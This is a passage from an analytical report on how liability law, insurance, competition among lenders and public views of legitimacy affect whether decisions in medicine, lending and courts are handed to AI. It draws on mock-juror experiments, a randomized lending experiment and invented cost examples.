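The boundaries between the rows are loose. A bad prescription renewal can harm a patient, and that harm is a later fact, but it is rare and hard to trace to one renewal, so in practice doctors compare the machine's decisions with those of other doctors. Medicine uses several kinds of label. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* lists measurements such as height alongside proxies and experts' readings of images. If a radiologist's opinion is the only evidence that a tumour exists, that label belongs in the second row.

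Agreement with experts is a weaker test because it counts every improvement on the experts as a mistake. Suppose doctors are right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and a machine in 95%, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

If a machine's yes-or-no diagnoses are graded against those of doctors who are right 90% of the time, a machine that is right 95% of the time scores only 86%, assuming its errors are independent of theirs. A perfect machine would score 90%, and one that copied the doctors' every error would score 100%. Grading against the majority view of three such doctors helps, since the majority is right about 97% of the time if their errors are independent, but it doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes using consistent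 expert decisions as labels alongside recorded outcomes in child-maltreatment screening, but those labels will also be wrong when all the experts make the same mistake.

Machines that learn from experts can surpass them. Grove and Meehl describe a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who had 29 clinicians' ratings of whether patients' personality tests indicated psychosis or neurosis. He fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings, then compared the formulas and the clinicians with the patients' psychiatric diagnoses. Every formula beat the clinician it imitated, because it applied that clinician's weights more consistently. The gain was small, but it appeared in 15 replications. Goldberg could detect it only because he had diagnoses that were separate from the ratings. If he had used the clinicians' ratings as the only standard, he would have counted each improvement as an error.

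The same limit applies to an AI arbitrator trained on past awards. An institution that mainly wants to save money may still hand over decisions to a machine that is no worse than its staff. Expert labels are also available the same day. Prescription renewals are therefore better candidates than their weak labels suggest. In sentencing and custody cases, even perfect agreement with past judges wouldn't show whether those judges were right.

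### Splitting off the measurable part

Most real decisions mix facts with value judgments, so perhaps a machine could handle the measurable part and people could handle the rest. Some old evidence supports a different division, in which people assess the details of a case and a formula combines their assessments into a prediction. In one study that Meehl reviewed, skilled readers rated specific features of case interviews. A crude formula that combined their ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with how new cases later progressed, while the same readers' overall predictions had no validity.

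Letting people make the final decision has a weaker record. In another study in Meehl's book, fourteen counsellors forecast students' grades. Those who saw a formula's prediction first still tended to do worse than the formula alone, although the result was only borderline significant. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, a model's predictions about self-injury were correct for 67% of patients and clinicians' for 63%, which was not a significant difference. Adding the clinicians' predictions to the model didn't help. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which human–AI combinations did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. The paper attributes this to experiments that gave people too little opportunity to learn, which is plausible because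 most people need practice to use a tool well.

Those results are about prediction, and the reason for keeping a human may be the values instead. In that case, splitting the decision doesn't hand it over to the machine. If a machine estimates the risk and a judge weighs it against everything else, the decision is still at level 1. Doctors still decided on treatment after the eye scan, but the scan reached a higher level because its measurable part was itself a decision, whether to refer the patient or wait a year, and doctors could check for the disease.

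An institution can also settle the value question once for a whole class of cases, as Kentucky's criteria do for lesser charges. Someone decided in advance how much risk to accept, so a specialist only has to check whether a defendant qualifies, and software could do that. But a defendant with unusual circumstances gets the same answer as everyone else, at least until a judge hears the case. Much less of a custody decision can be separated from the value question. A machine could work out each parent's income and the length of the school run, but parents who have gone to court are rarely disputing those facts.

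## Legal liability: who pays when the machine is wrong

A hospital may keep its radiologists despite good evidence that software reads scans better, because it worries about lawsuits. When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient's lawyer knows whom to sue, and the hospital's insurer can set premiums using decades of claims. The lawyer has to work out whom to sue if software misses the tumour and no doctor has looked at the scan, and the insurer has few past claims to base a price on.

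### Four answers to who pays

Most claims over a bad professional decision are for negligence. A patient has to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, did less than a reasonably careful doctor would, and harmed her as a result. A mistake alone doesn't prove negligence, since careful doctors make them too. If professionals pay when the machine is wrong, they bear the risk of automation while their employers keep most of the savings, so the interviewee who refused to take instructions from an algorithm unless someone relieved them of liability was reasoning soundly.

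In practice the employer often pays the damages, because employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence. An organisation that pays both wages and damages can compare what it would save in wages by using AI with what it might owe for the AI's mistakes. Waymo is in roughly this position, since it has no driver to pay or blame. Lenders also bear the losses from their bad loans, though they seldom pay for wrongly refusing an applicant.

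Product liability puts the cost on the vendor. The patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but under strict liability she needn't show that anyone was careless. A vendor that pays for errors has a reason to fix them, and one fix protects every customer's patients. It also has a reason to sell its software as advice and leave the decision to the user, though a few makers of medical AI have insured their own products.

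Judges are the clearest case in which nobody pays. In the United States and many other countries, a litigant can't sue a judge for damages over a ruling, however bad it was. This immunity lets judges rule without worrying that every loser will sue them, and the remedy for a bad ruling is an appeal. A judge can't be sued for following a risk score or for ignoring a good one, so liability can't be the main reason judges still decide bail. It is much less clear whether immunity would protect a company whose software made the ruling.

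### When is the machine cheaper?

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans to read. Its doctors cost $300,000 and miss 20 cases, while AI costs $50,000 and misses 15. Each miss costs $20,000 in expected damages, an average over many patients who never sue and a few who win a great deal. (All these figures are invented.) The totals are

Doctors: 300,000 + 20 × 20,000 = $700,000

AI: 50,000 + 15 × 20,000 = $350,000

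Now suppose courts penalise a miss by AI *m* times as heavily as a miss by a doctor. The AI then costs 50,000 + 300,000*m*, and the two options cost the same when

*m* = 650,000 / 300,000 ≈ 2.17

AI is cheaper unless courts treat its misses more than about 2.17 times as harshly as doctors' misses. Most of that margin comes from saved wages. If the AI missed 20 cases, as the doctors do, the threshold would still be about 1.6.

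If the vendor agrees to pay the damages and still charges $50,000, the hospital saves $650,000 whatever the courts do. No vendor could offer that price for long, because it expects to pay out $300,000*m* in damages and has to add that to what it charges. The hospital won't pay more than the $700,000 its doctors cost, so the threshold for *m* is again 2.17.

The arrangement still matters because it changes who bears the uncertainty. Suppose one miss in 100 leads to a $2 million payment and the rest cost nothing. A hospital with 15 misses a year has about a 14% chance of at least one such payment, which could ruin a small hospital. A vendor with 200 such hospitals expects about 30 payments a year and can budget for them. It can also reduce them. At *m* = 1, cutting misses by a third would save it $20 million a year. But a faulty update could raise misses at all 200 hospitals at once, and a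 hospital that pays no damages has less reason to watch for the increase.

### What mock jurors do

Nobody knows the real value of *m*, but experiments show how people assign blame when a doctor works with AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published one in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Each of 1,334 people read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer, and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient under each of five conditions.

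| What the jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

With about 130 people per group, the drop from 56.3% to 50% could easily be chance, so an AI that makes the same mistake has no clear effect on how people judge the radiologist. They judge the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI found the bleed that the radiologist missed. Disclosing the AI's error rate removed that penalty in the brain-bleed case but made much less difference in the cancer case. Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people tend to think of AI as magic that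 gets everything right, and go easier on a doctor who contradicted it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged the case of a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, and made the same error. In the single-read version, 106 of 142 jurors (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-read version. Reading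 the scan first without the AI thus reduced blame to about the level found in the earlier experiment when no AI was used.

Treatment decisions show a related pattern. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed after a chemotherapy dose. American adults rated the doctor's decision 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness if she had accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose, and 4.74 if she had rejected it. When the AI advised an unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally. The American results replicate those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). German physicians, who stood in for the experts that German courts appoint, also preferred the doctor who accepted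 standard advice (6.03 against 5.31). These gaps are under a point, but they run against the common worry that malpractice law discourages doctors from using AI. If anything, it may discourage them from disagreeing with it. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the scan experiments, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the penalty for disagreeing is too high, and that patients undergo unnecessary follow-up tests as a result.

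None of these experiments measured *m*, because a human doctor made the decision in every version, but they do suggest a rough limit. If 56.3% of jurors side with the patient when a doctor working alone misses a brain bleed, an AI that lost every case would lose only 1.78 times as often as the doctor. Reaching 2.17 would also take larger awards or more patients suing. Both seem possible, particularly if lawyers can show that the same software made the same mistake on hundreds of people.

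Real trials differ from these vignettes in ways that could push the results in either direction. The mock jurors read a short text and answered alone, without opposing experts, a judge's instructions or other jurors, and they didn't set damages. Real jurors may also see the scan itself. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a miss once someone has pointed out the abnormality and even a layperson can see it. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, where the outcome depends on what lawyers expect a jury to do. The researchers used invented cases partly because real ones take years and settlements are usually private. The experiments are decent evidence about the direction of blame, but poor evidence about how much a defendant would pay.

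### The human who takes the blame

The radiologist in these vignettes controlled her own reading. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines people who had much less control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the system's reputation and its builders.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot stopped working, and control passed to pilots who were more used to monitoring the aircraft than flying it. They stalled it, and it hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not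 yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a bad handoff can only be the pilot's failure.

Something similar happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down.

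Elish writes about public blame and says she isn't analysing legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Its operators had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. So the human seems to absorb blame mainly when they look as if they could have stepped in, which describes level 2 almost exactly. An organisation that moves to level 3 saves the reviewer's wages but loses the person who would have taken the blame.

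### Insurance as a brake

Insurance lets a small clinic swap a 14% chance of a ruinous payment for a yearly premium. If the policy covers doctors' misses but not the software's, the clinic has a reason to keep its doctors even when the software is better.

American insurers have started to exclude some harms involving AI from business policies. Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, so they covered it by default. In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts the standard forms that most general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes harms such as libel) arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal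 and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a firm's products and finished work.

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers fear thousands of identical claims from a single error, with little loss history to price them from. One miscalibrated system can pass thousands of defective parts before anyone notices. The vendor's faulty update at 200 hospitals poses the same problem.

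It is hard to say how far the exclusions have spread. Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance, counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, up from none in mid-2025 (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley had all filed by April, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. That headline goes further than the evidence, because a filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion in a state, and one insurer can file in dozens of states for several types of policy. In July a Verisk vice president who had helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Some insurers may hold back, because a policy full of exclusions is harder to sell and a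 rival could cover AI for an extra premium.

These exclusions probably affect the decisions in this forecast less than the filing counts suggest. Claims over a misdiagnosis normally fall under malpractice insurance, not general liability. The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that it had no AI exclusion, though other carriers were adding special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI. The ISO forms also apply only to generative AI, but Lyons describes a definition that includes any trained model able to create "content or responses", so a lawyer could argue about whether an eye scanner's referral is a response. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Uncertainty about whether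 it is covered may deter a cautious hospital nearly as much as a known lack of cover.

### Europe makes the vendor answer

The European Union is moving more of the cost to vendors. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product however the vendor supplies it. Makers are liable for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, even when they are not at fault.

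The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, the court presumes the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its role in the injury, was likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Makers also stay liable for defects that arise later through updates or machine learning under their control.

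Two other provisions of the directive affect the moral crumple zone. A maker's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because someone else, such as a careless doctor, also contributed to the harm, and a contract can't limit it. The maker can therefore no longer defeat the patient's claim by pointing to the clinician who signed, although national law may let it recover part of the money afterwards. The patient can still sue the clinician for negligence.

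A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so a miss doesn't by itself prove a defect. The directive doesn't specify whether the public may expect more from software than from doctors. The maker of the AI in the example would surely argue that 15 misses, against the doctors' 20, is safe enough. If courts agree, the maker will pay nothing for many of those misses, and *m* could fall below 1. If courts expect near perfection, *m* will rise. Makers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove that defence for some products.

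The directive excludes pure economic loss and discrimination when they are the only harm. Someone wrongly refused a loan, job or benefit therefore has no claim under it, though they may have one under other laws. The new rules matter for medicine and cars but have little effect on lending or hiring.

The EU's product liability rules will take effect unevenly. Less than four months before the deadline for adopting them, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the necessary national laws. Twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no public progress. The directive will probably make European hospitals somewhat more willing to let medical software decide, because a solvent vendor will be liable if the software is defective, but small vendors may find that risk too expensive to take on.

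### Human judgment or human signatures

Defenders of the present system say that liability preserves human judgment, because a doctor who can be sued will review the AI's recommendation carefully. Critics say that liability only ensures a doctor signs off on the recommendation, not that she exercises her own judgment.

The hospital's figures show how the second outcome could come about. Suppose it pays doctors $3 a scan to glance at the AI's result and sign. This adds $30,000 and catches nothing, but courts treat the 15 misses as a doctor's. The total is $380,000, which is less than the total for AI alone once *m* exceeds 1.1, so even a mild penalty on machine decisions makes the signature worth buying. If doctors instead read every scan properly after the AI and catch 5 of its 15 misses, the hospital pays $350,000 for doctors and software and $200,000 in damages, or $550,000 in all. Careful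 reading saves money over a bare signature only if courts penalise a miss that a doctor signed off without reading the scan properly about 1.6 times as heavily as an ordinary one.

The experiments partly support this. Jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who missed what the AI had also missed than on one who had worked alone, so signing off on the AI's mistakes looks fairly safe legally. Overruling the AI was legally risky. Both findings give doctors a reason to agree with the AI. But the radiologists in those vignettes had read the scan, and jurors might be far less forgiving of one who signed off after four seconds.

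The double-read result is the best evidence for the other side. Jurors gave doctors credit for forming a judgment before seeing the AI's, so a hospital that fears lawsuits has some reason to pay for that first reading. However, the experiment covered only cases in which the AI was right. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading helps when the AI also misses the abnormality, and a doctor who quickly signs off on the AI's reading would not catch those misses.

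On balance, liability seems to keep a human in the process without reliably keeping that person attentive. It is better at keeping them attentive where patients' lawyers can obtain review times and ask about them in court. Because the forecast usually counts signed cases as level 1 or 2, liability will tend to delay the recorded handover longer than the real one.

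## Competitive pressure: who loses by waiting

The hospital in the liability example compared doctors with software as if it had no rivals. If a nearby hospital started returning scan results overnight, the first hospital might also lose patients by staying with doctors. Competitive pressure can come from rivals who take customers, adversaries who act faster, the need to cut budgets, and growing queues.

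Lenders and AI laboratories mostly face pressure from rivals. Card issuers also face pressure from thieves, who try the next card while the bank is still reviewing the last one. A legislature can relieve the pressure from rivals by requiring every lender to have a person read each application, because then no lender loses customers to a faster one. A similar rule for card issuers would not slow the thieves, so decisions handed to AI because of adversaries should be harder to return to people.

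An office comes under pressure when its funder cuts its budget without reducing its workload. Queues can grow even when funding is steady. An office that receives 1,050 cases a month and decides 1,000 has 600 waiting after a year and 3,000 after five. At that point, a new case waits three months.

A criminal court is a monopoly. Defendants can't take their cases to a faster court, and no opponent gains by deciding before the judge does. The pressure to use AI therefore comes from the court's budget and its backlog, and the backlog mostly hurts the people waiting. A court with a three-month backlog keeps all of its cases, whereas a car lender that slow would soon have no customers. Some other monopolies do have adversaries, such as the fraudsters a tax office deals with or the opposing army in a war.

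### When software costs less than a person

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, give a condition for replacing a person with an AI system. Moving a task to the system lowers an organisation's risk-adjusted cost if and only if

*C*′ + λ*R*′ < *C* + λ*R*

*C* is the cost of the person per unit of time, including pay and benefits, and it rises with skill. *C*′ is the cost of the AI system, made up of the running cost, an amount that rises with capability, and a share of the training cost. That share falls as more deployments use the same system. *R* is the risk of employing the person, who may make mistakes, miss work or resign. *R*′ is a weighted sum of the AI's risks, which are unreliable output, trouble with regulators and damage to the organisation's reputation. λ converts risk into money and is larger for a more cautious organisation.

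In the hospital example, the doctors' pay and the price of the software are the direct costs, and the expected damages are λ*R* and λ*R*′.

In this model, the cheapest candidate gets the whole task. If the law reserves a minimum share for humans and AI is cheaper, the organisation gives humans exactly that minimum. The hospital that paid doctors $3 a scan to glance and sign did something similar.

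The model leaves out a good deal. It treats a finished task as equally valuable whoever does it, so a quicker answer earns nothing extra. It has no cost of switching, and it takes the risks as given without explaining how regulators, courts or insurers produce them. Banerjee and colleagues present it as theory and don't test it on real firms. The biggest omission for this forecast is rivals. A simple repair is to add *G*, the profit an organisation would lose to rivals by waiting, to the human side:

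*C*′ + λ*R*′ < *C* + λ*R* + *G*

For a court, *G* is zero.

### Two lenders who would both rather wait

Suppose two lenders share 1,000 applicants, each of whom borrows from one of them, and each loan earns $500. Automation costs $60 per loan in extra errors. If only one lender automates, its faster answers raise its share of applicants from 50% to 70%. Each lender's profit therefore depends on whether the other automates.

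| | Rival stays manual | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Lender stays manual | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Lender automates | $308,000 | $220,000 |

If only one of two lenders automates, it earns $440 on each of 700 loans, while its rival earns $500 on each of 300. Automating earns a lender $58,000 more if its rival stays manual and $70,000 more if its rival automates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both automate and each earns $30,000 less than if neither had. A promise to stay manual wouldn't help much, because either lender could gain $58,000 by breaking it.

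Here *G* is $100,000, the profit on the 200 customers at stake. One lender's gain is the other's loss, so the two cancel out when both automate, leaving only the cost of the errors. A company that owned both lenders would compare $500,000 with $440,000 and leave the work to people.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reaches a similar result, but in its model the harm comes from laid-off workers spending less, not from errors. A firm keeps all the savings from its own automation but shares the lost sales with its rivals. With illustrative figures, firms in a very competitive market automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit. A monopolist doesn't over-automate, because it bears all the lost sales itself.

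The two-lender result depends heavily on the invented numbers. Automating first pays only if it raises the lender's share above about 57%. The example also ignores wages. If automation saved more than $60 a loan in staff costs, both lenders would be better off and would automate even without a rival. Borrowers may gain even from a race that hurts the lenders, because they get answers sooner.

### A lender that tried both

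Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied an experiment at a large American car lender. Dealers send a customer's application to several lenders, which bid for the loan. From 2013 this lender randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to one of its human underwriters or to a program that decided alone. About 2 million applications went through the experiment and 140,000 became loans, according to the researchers' 2021 slides.

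The program's loans were 10.2% more profitable, returning about 29.1% against 26.4% for the human underwriters' loans. Their default rate was 6.8% lower, roughly 22% against 23.5%, and their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher. Jansen and colleagues found that the underwriters did about as well as the program on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The usual advice is the reverse, to automate the easy cases and leave the hard ones to experts.

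Some of the gap may come from the underwriters' incentives rather than their judgment. The lender restricted risky borrowers' loans when they exceeded 125% of the car's value, and its underwriters approved many risky loans just below that line. Among loans just below the line, the program's had a default rate 8 points lower than the underwriters' after three years. Indarte (2021) points out that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. A better pay scheme might have closed part of the gap without any software.

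Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison between different lenders. But the study covers one firm with unusually risky customers, and the researchers couldn't see the applicants it rejected. Many of the loans were still running, so their profits are partly projections. The loans observed for their full term show nearly the same gap, though (2.5 points instead of 2.7). Indarte also doubts the result would carry over to small-business lending, where more depends on information that application forms don't capture, and asks whether competition would erode the extra profit once other lenders automated too.

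In the terms of the two-lender example, automating reduced this lender's losses from errors, so it had good reason to automate even if no rival ever did.

Not all other car lenders have followed. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, found that Capital One and Ford Credit automated almost all their car-loan decisions, while Nissan's finance arm still made more than half of its decisions manually and Fifth Third Bank made all of them manually. The overall automated share barely changed between 2018 and 2022. If waiting hurt lenders as much as in the example, the manual lenders should have switched or shrunk. Both methods seem able to coexist in this market for years, despite competition.

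One reason to keep human underwriters may be that they protect lenders when conditions change unexpectedly. Khoei compared loans just above and below credit-score cut-offs at Nissan and Volkswagen, where the chance of automated approval jumped. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, automated and manual loans near the cut-offs performed about equally well. After it began, automated loans became 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years, relative to manual ones. The size of that estimate is hard to believe, since only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted in that time, and it applies only to the small group of borrowers whose method of approval depended on the cut-off. The finding that automated loans did worse is more credible, because fully automated lenders also did worse during the pandemic than lenders that used both methods.

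During the pandemic, mixed lenders sent only modestly more applications to people, because they had too few underwriters and hiring was slow. A lender that had dismissed its underwriters years earlier would have found it even harder to shift work back to people. The substitution condition leaves out this switching cost, which makes a handover more durable than the yearly savings alone would suggest.

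### Faster mortgages

The best evidence on speed comes from mortgages. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2019) uses loan records from across the American market to compare lenders whose application process ran entirely online with other lenders. The online lenders' market share rose from 2% to 8% between 2010 and 2016. They processed applications about 20% faster (about 10 days in the 2018 working paper), after adjusting for recorded differences in borrowers and loans. The paper also reports default rates about 25% lower on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, then the riskiest part of the market.

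The online lenders also slowed down less when demand rose. When applications nationwide doubled, processing took 13.5 days longer at traditional lenders but only 7.5 days longer at online ones. A court with a backlog could presumably use that flexibility too, but it wouldn't lose cases to other courts without it.

Borrowers chose their own lenders, so those who applied online may have been more careful. The online lenders also still employed human underwriters, so the study shows what partial automation can do but provides little evidence about level 3. These lenders sold most of their loans through government-backed channels, such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so much of the cost of a bad loan fell on someone else. In the two-lender example, that would reduce the $60 and make the race more tempting.

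A gain of six points of market share in six years is much slower than a jump from 50% to 70%, but established banks did react. *Investing in Lending Technology* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that the arrival of technology-based lenders led commercial banks to spend more on information technology, especially software, although such spending doesn't yet amount to handing decisions to AI.

### What pushes the other way

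Regulators can make automation less attractive, and the two-lender example suggests they should act early. While both lenders still make decisions manually, a fee of about $83 on each automated loan is enough to make automating first unprofitable. Once both have automated, the fee must exceed $140 before either would go back, because a lender that goes back alone loses 200 customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also favour a tax on automation, since no voluntary agreement between firms holds in their model. A rule requiring human decisions would return $30,000 to each lender, so established firms might welcome it.

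A manual lender can stay in business if customers pay extra for a human, but the premium has to be large. With an automated rival, the manual lender has 300 customers and needs to earn $733 per loan, $233 more than before, to match the $220,000 it would make by automating. Borrowers with complicated finances might pay that to have someone listen, although many of them will be the least able to afford it. Car dealers may also value a human underwriter. According to Khoei, lenders with close ties to dealers keep underwriters partly because underwriters can take the dealer's input and handle deals that bundle a loan with insurance or servicing.

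Reputation matters most for the first firm to automate. If bad publicity kept its share below 57%, automation wouldn't pay, and its rival would have little reason to follow. Once both have automated, an angry customer can't switch to a manual lender, so either firm would lose less business in a scandal. The second large firm's decision to automate is therefore a better sign than the first's that a handover will last.

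## Legitimacy: when people demand a human decision-maker

A lender that automates too early may lose customers. A court has no customers, but it depends on people accepting its rulings, including the people who lose their cases. Legal psychologists have found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. This perceived procedural fairness is about how someone reached a decision, whatever the result. If the public won't accept a machine's verdict, an excellent accuracy record may not help the court much.

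When an agency's software refuses a man's claim for disability benefit, he may want a human to decide because he thinks a human would be right more often, because he wants to describe his condition to someone and hear why the claim failed, or because he feels somebody should be accountable for the refusal. Better test results would meet the demand for accuracy, and software can take a statement and give reasons, but it can't be held accountable. Resistance should therefore fade as machines improve if people mostly want accuracy, but if they want an accountable person, it will persist and concerns about legitimacy will keep such decisions at level 1 or 2.

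### Why a correct verdict might still be disrespectful

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that a machine's verdict can degrade someone even when it is right. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people in front of them, including recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. In her view, showing this respect requires someone to understand what a life sentence or a refused treatment will mean for the person, make the decision anyway, and tell them. She calls this bearing the moral weight. Software can't do it because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability, and a judge who only reads out the software's answer doesn't do it either. Susienka also worries that people who stop making hard decisions will lose the capacity to make them.

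Many human decisions fail by the same standard. A judge who sets bail in two minutes, with forty more cases to hear, barely considers how jail will affect the defendant, and a biased judge may not try. So a decision isn't respectful merely because a human made it. Susienka could accept this and still argue that the remedy is better judging, and she does say that turning to AI means giving up on improving ourselves. But better judging takes money and time, and a defendant who is in jail in the meantime might reasonably prefer a machine that would release him tonight.

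Another of her objections is weaker. She says that statistical predictions are about people like me "in certain limited respects", and that I deserve a judgment about my own case. But a surgeon who calls an operation too risky also relies on what happened to other patients. The patient can still ask the surgeon whether his case is different, which is really a demand to be heard.

Susienka's main examples, the life sentence and the refused treatment, are both decisions that go against the person. Few people would feel slighted if software renewed their prescription. Her argument therefore seems to support an approve-only rule better than a rule requiring a human decision in every case. Susienka herself claims a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and leaves the boundaries to public debate.

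### What people rate as fair

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how Americans react to an AI judge. In the first experiment, 1,710 people each read about John Smith, who loses one of three cases: a refund claim for a $2,500 camera, a request for bail, or a plea for a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow how the decision was made. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent. Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human judge on a fairness scale from 1 to 7.

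A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, found a gap of 0.58 points. A hearing raised the AI judge's rating by 0.29 points and a decision people could understand raised it by 0.30, together about equal to the gap. People rated an AI judge that offered both as no less fair than a human judge who offered neither. But human judges gained about as much from the same improvements, so people still rated the AI below a human who offered both. An agency that now decides claims on paper, without a hearing, therefore has more to gain from an AI that offers both than a criminal court that already hears defendants.

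The gap was about as large for the camera as for the manslaughter sentence. If people objected to machines mainly when the stakes are high or the question is moral, we would expect a larger gap for the sentence. The type of case affected scores more than the type of judge did. An algorithm passing sentence scored about 4.4, while a human arbitrator ruling on the camera scored 3.6.

Chen and colleagues also asked people what they thought of the judge. Doubts about the judge's accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in the bail case, doubts about thoroughness for 27%, views on whether the judge understood John for 12%, and views on whether John had a chance to speak for only 2%. This suggests people mostly want accuracy. However, the percentages rest on the strong assumption that nothing left out of the analysis affected both people's view of the judge and their view of the procedure. The study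 also didn't ask whether anyone would answer for the decision, so a desire for accountability could explain some of the rest of the gap.

*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) compared four degrees of human involvement in decisions. Each of the 1,598 American participants read about one of these arrangements in three settings: predicting where violent crime will occur, admitting pupils to a school, and choosing where refugees should live. They rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7 without learning how any case turned out.

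| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human who sees the machine's prediction and always does their own analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who usually relies on the machine's prediction alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The machine, with no human able to override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

In the third arrangement, the human does little more than sign off, and people rated it about as fair as a human deciding alone. Public opinion may therefore not do much to stop officials from approving whatever the machine produces.

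People thought the machine was about as accurate as the human but still less fair, which doesn't fit well with the finding that accuracy explains much of the gap. One possible reason is that participants in the first study had just read that John lost, and may have doubted the judge who ruled against him. Another is that participants in this study were explicitly told that nobody could override the machine, which may have made them want a person to be accountable for the outcome. The participants were online workers, 63% of them men and most with degrees, so the averages may not hold for the general public.

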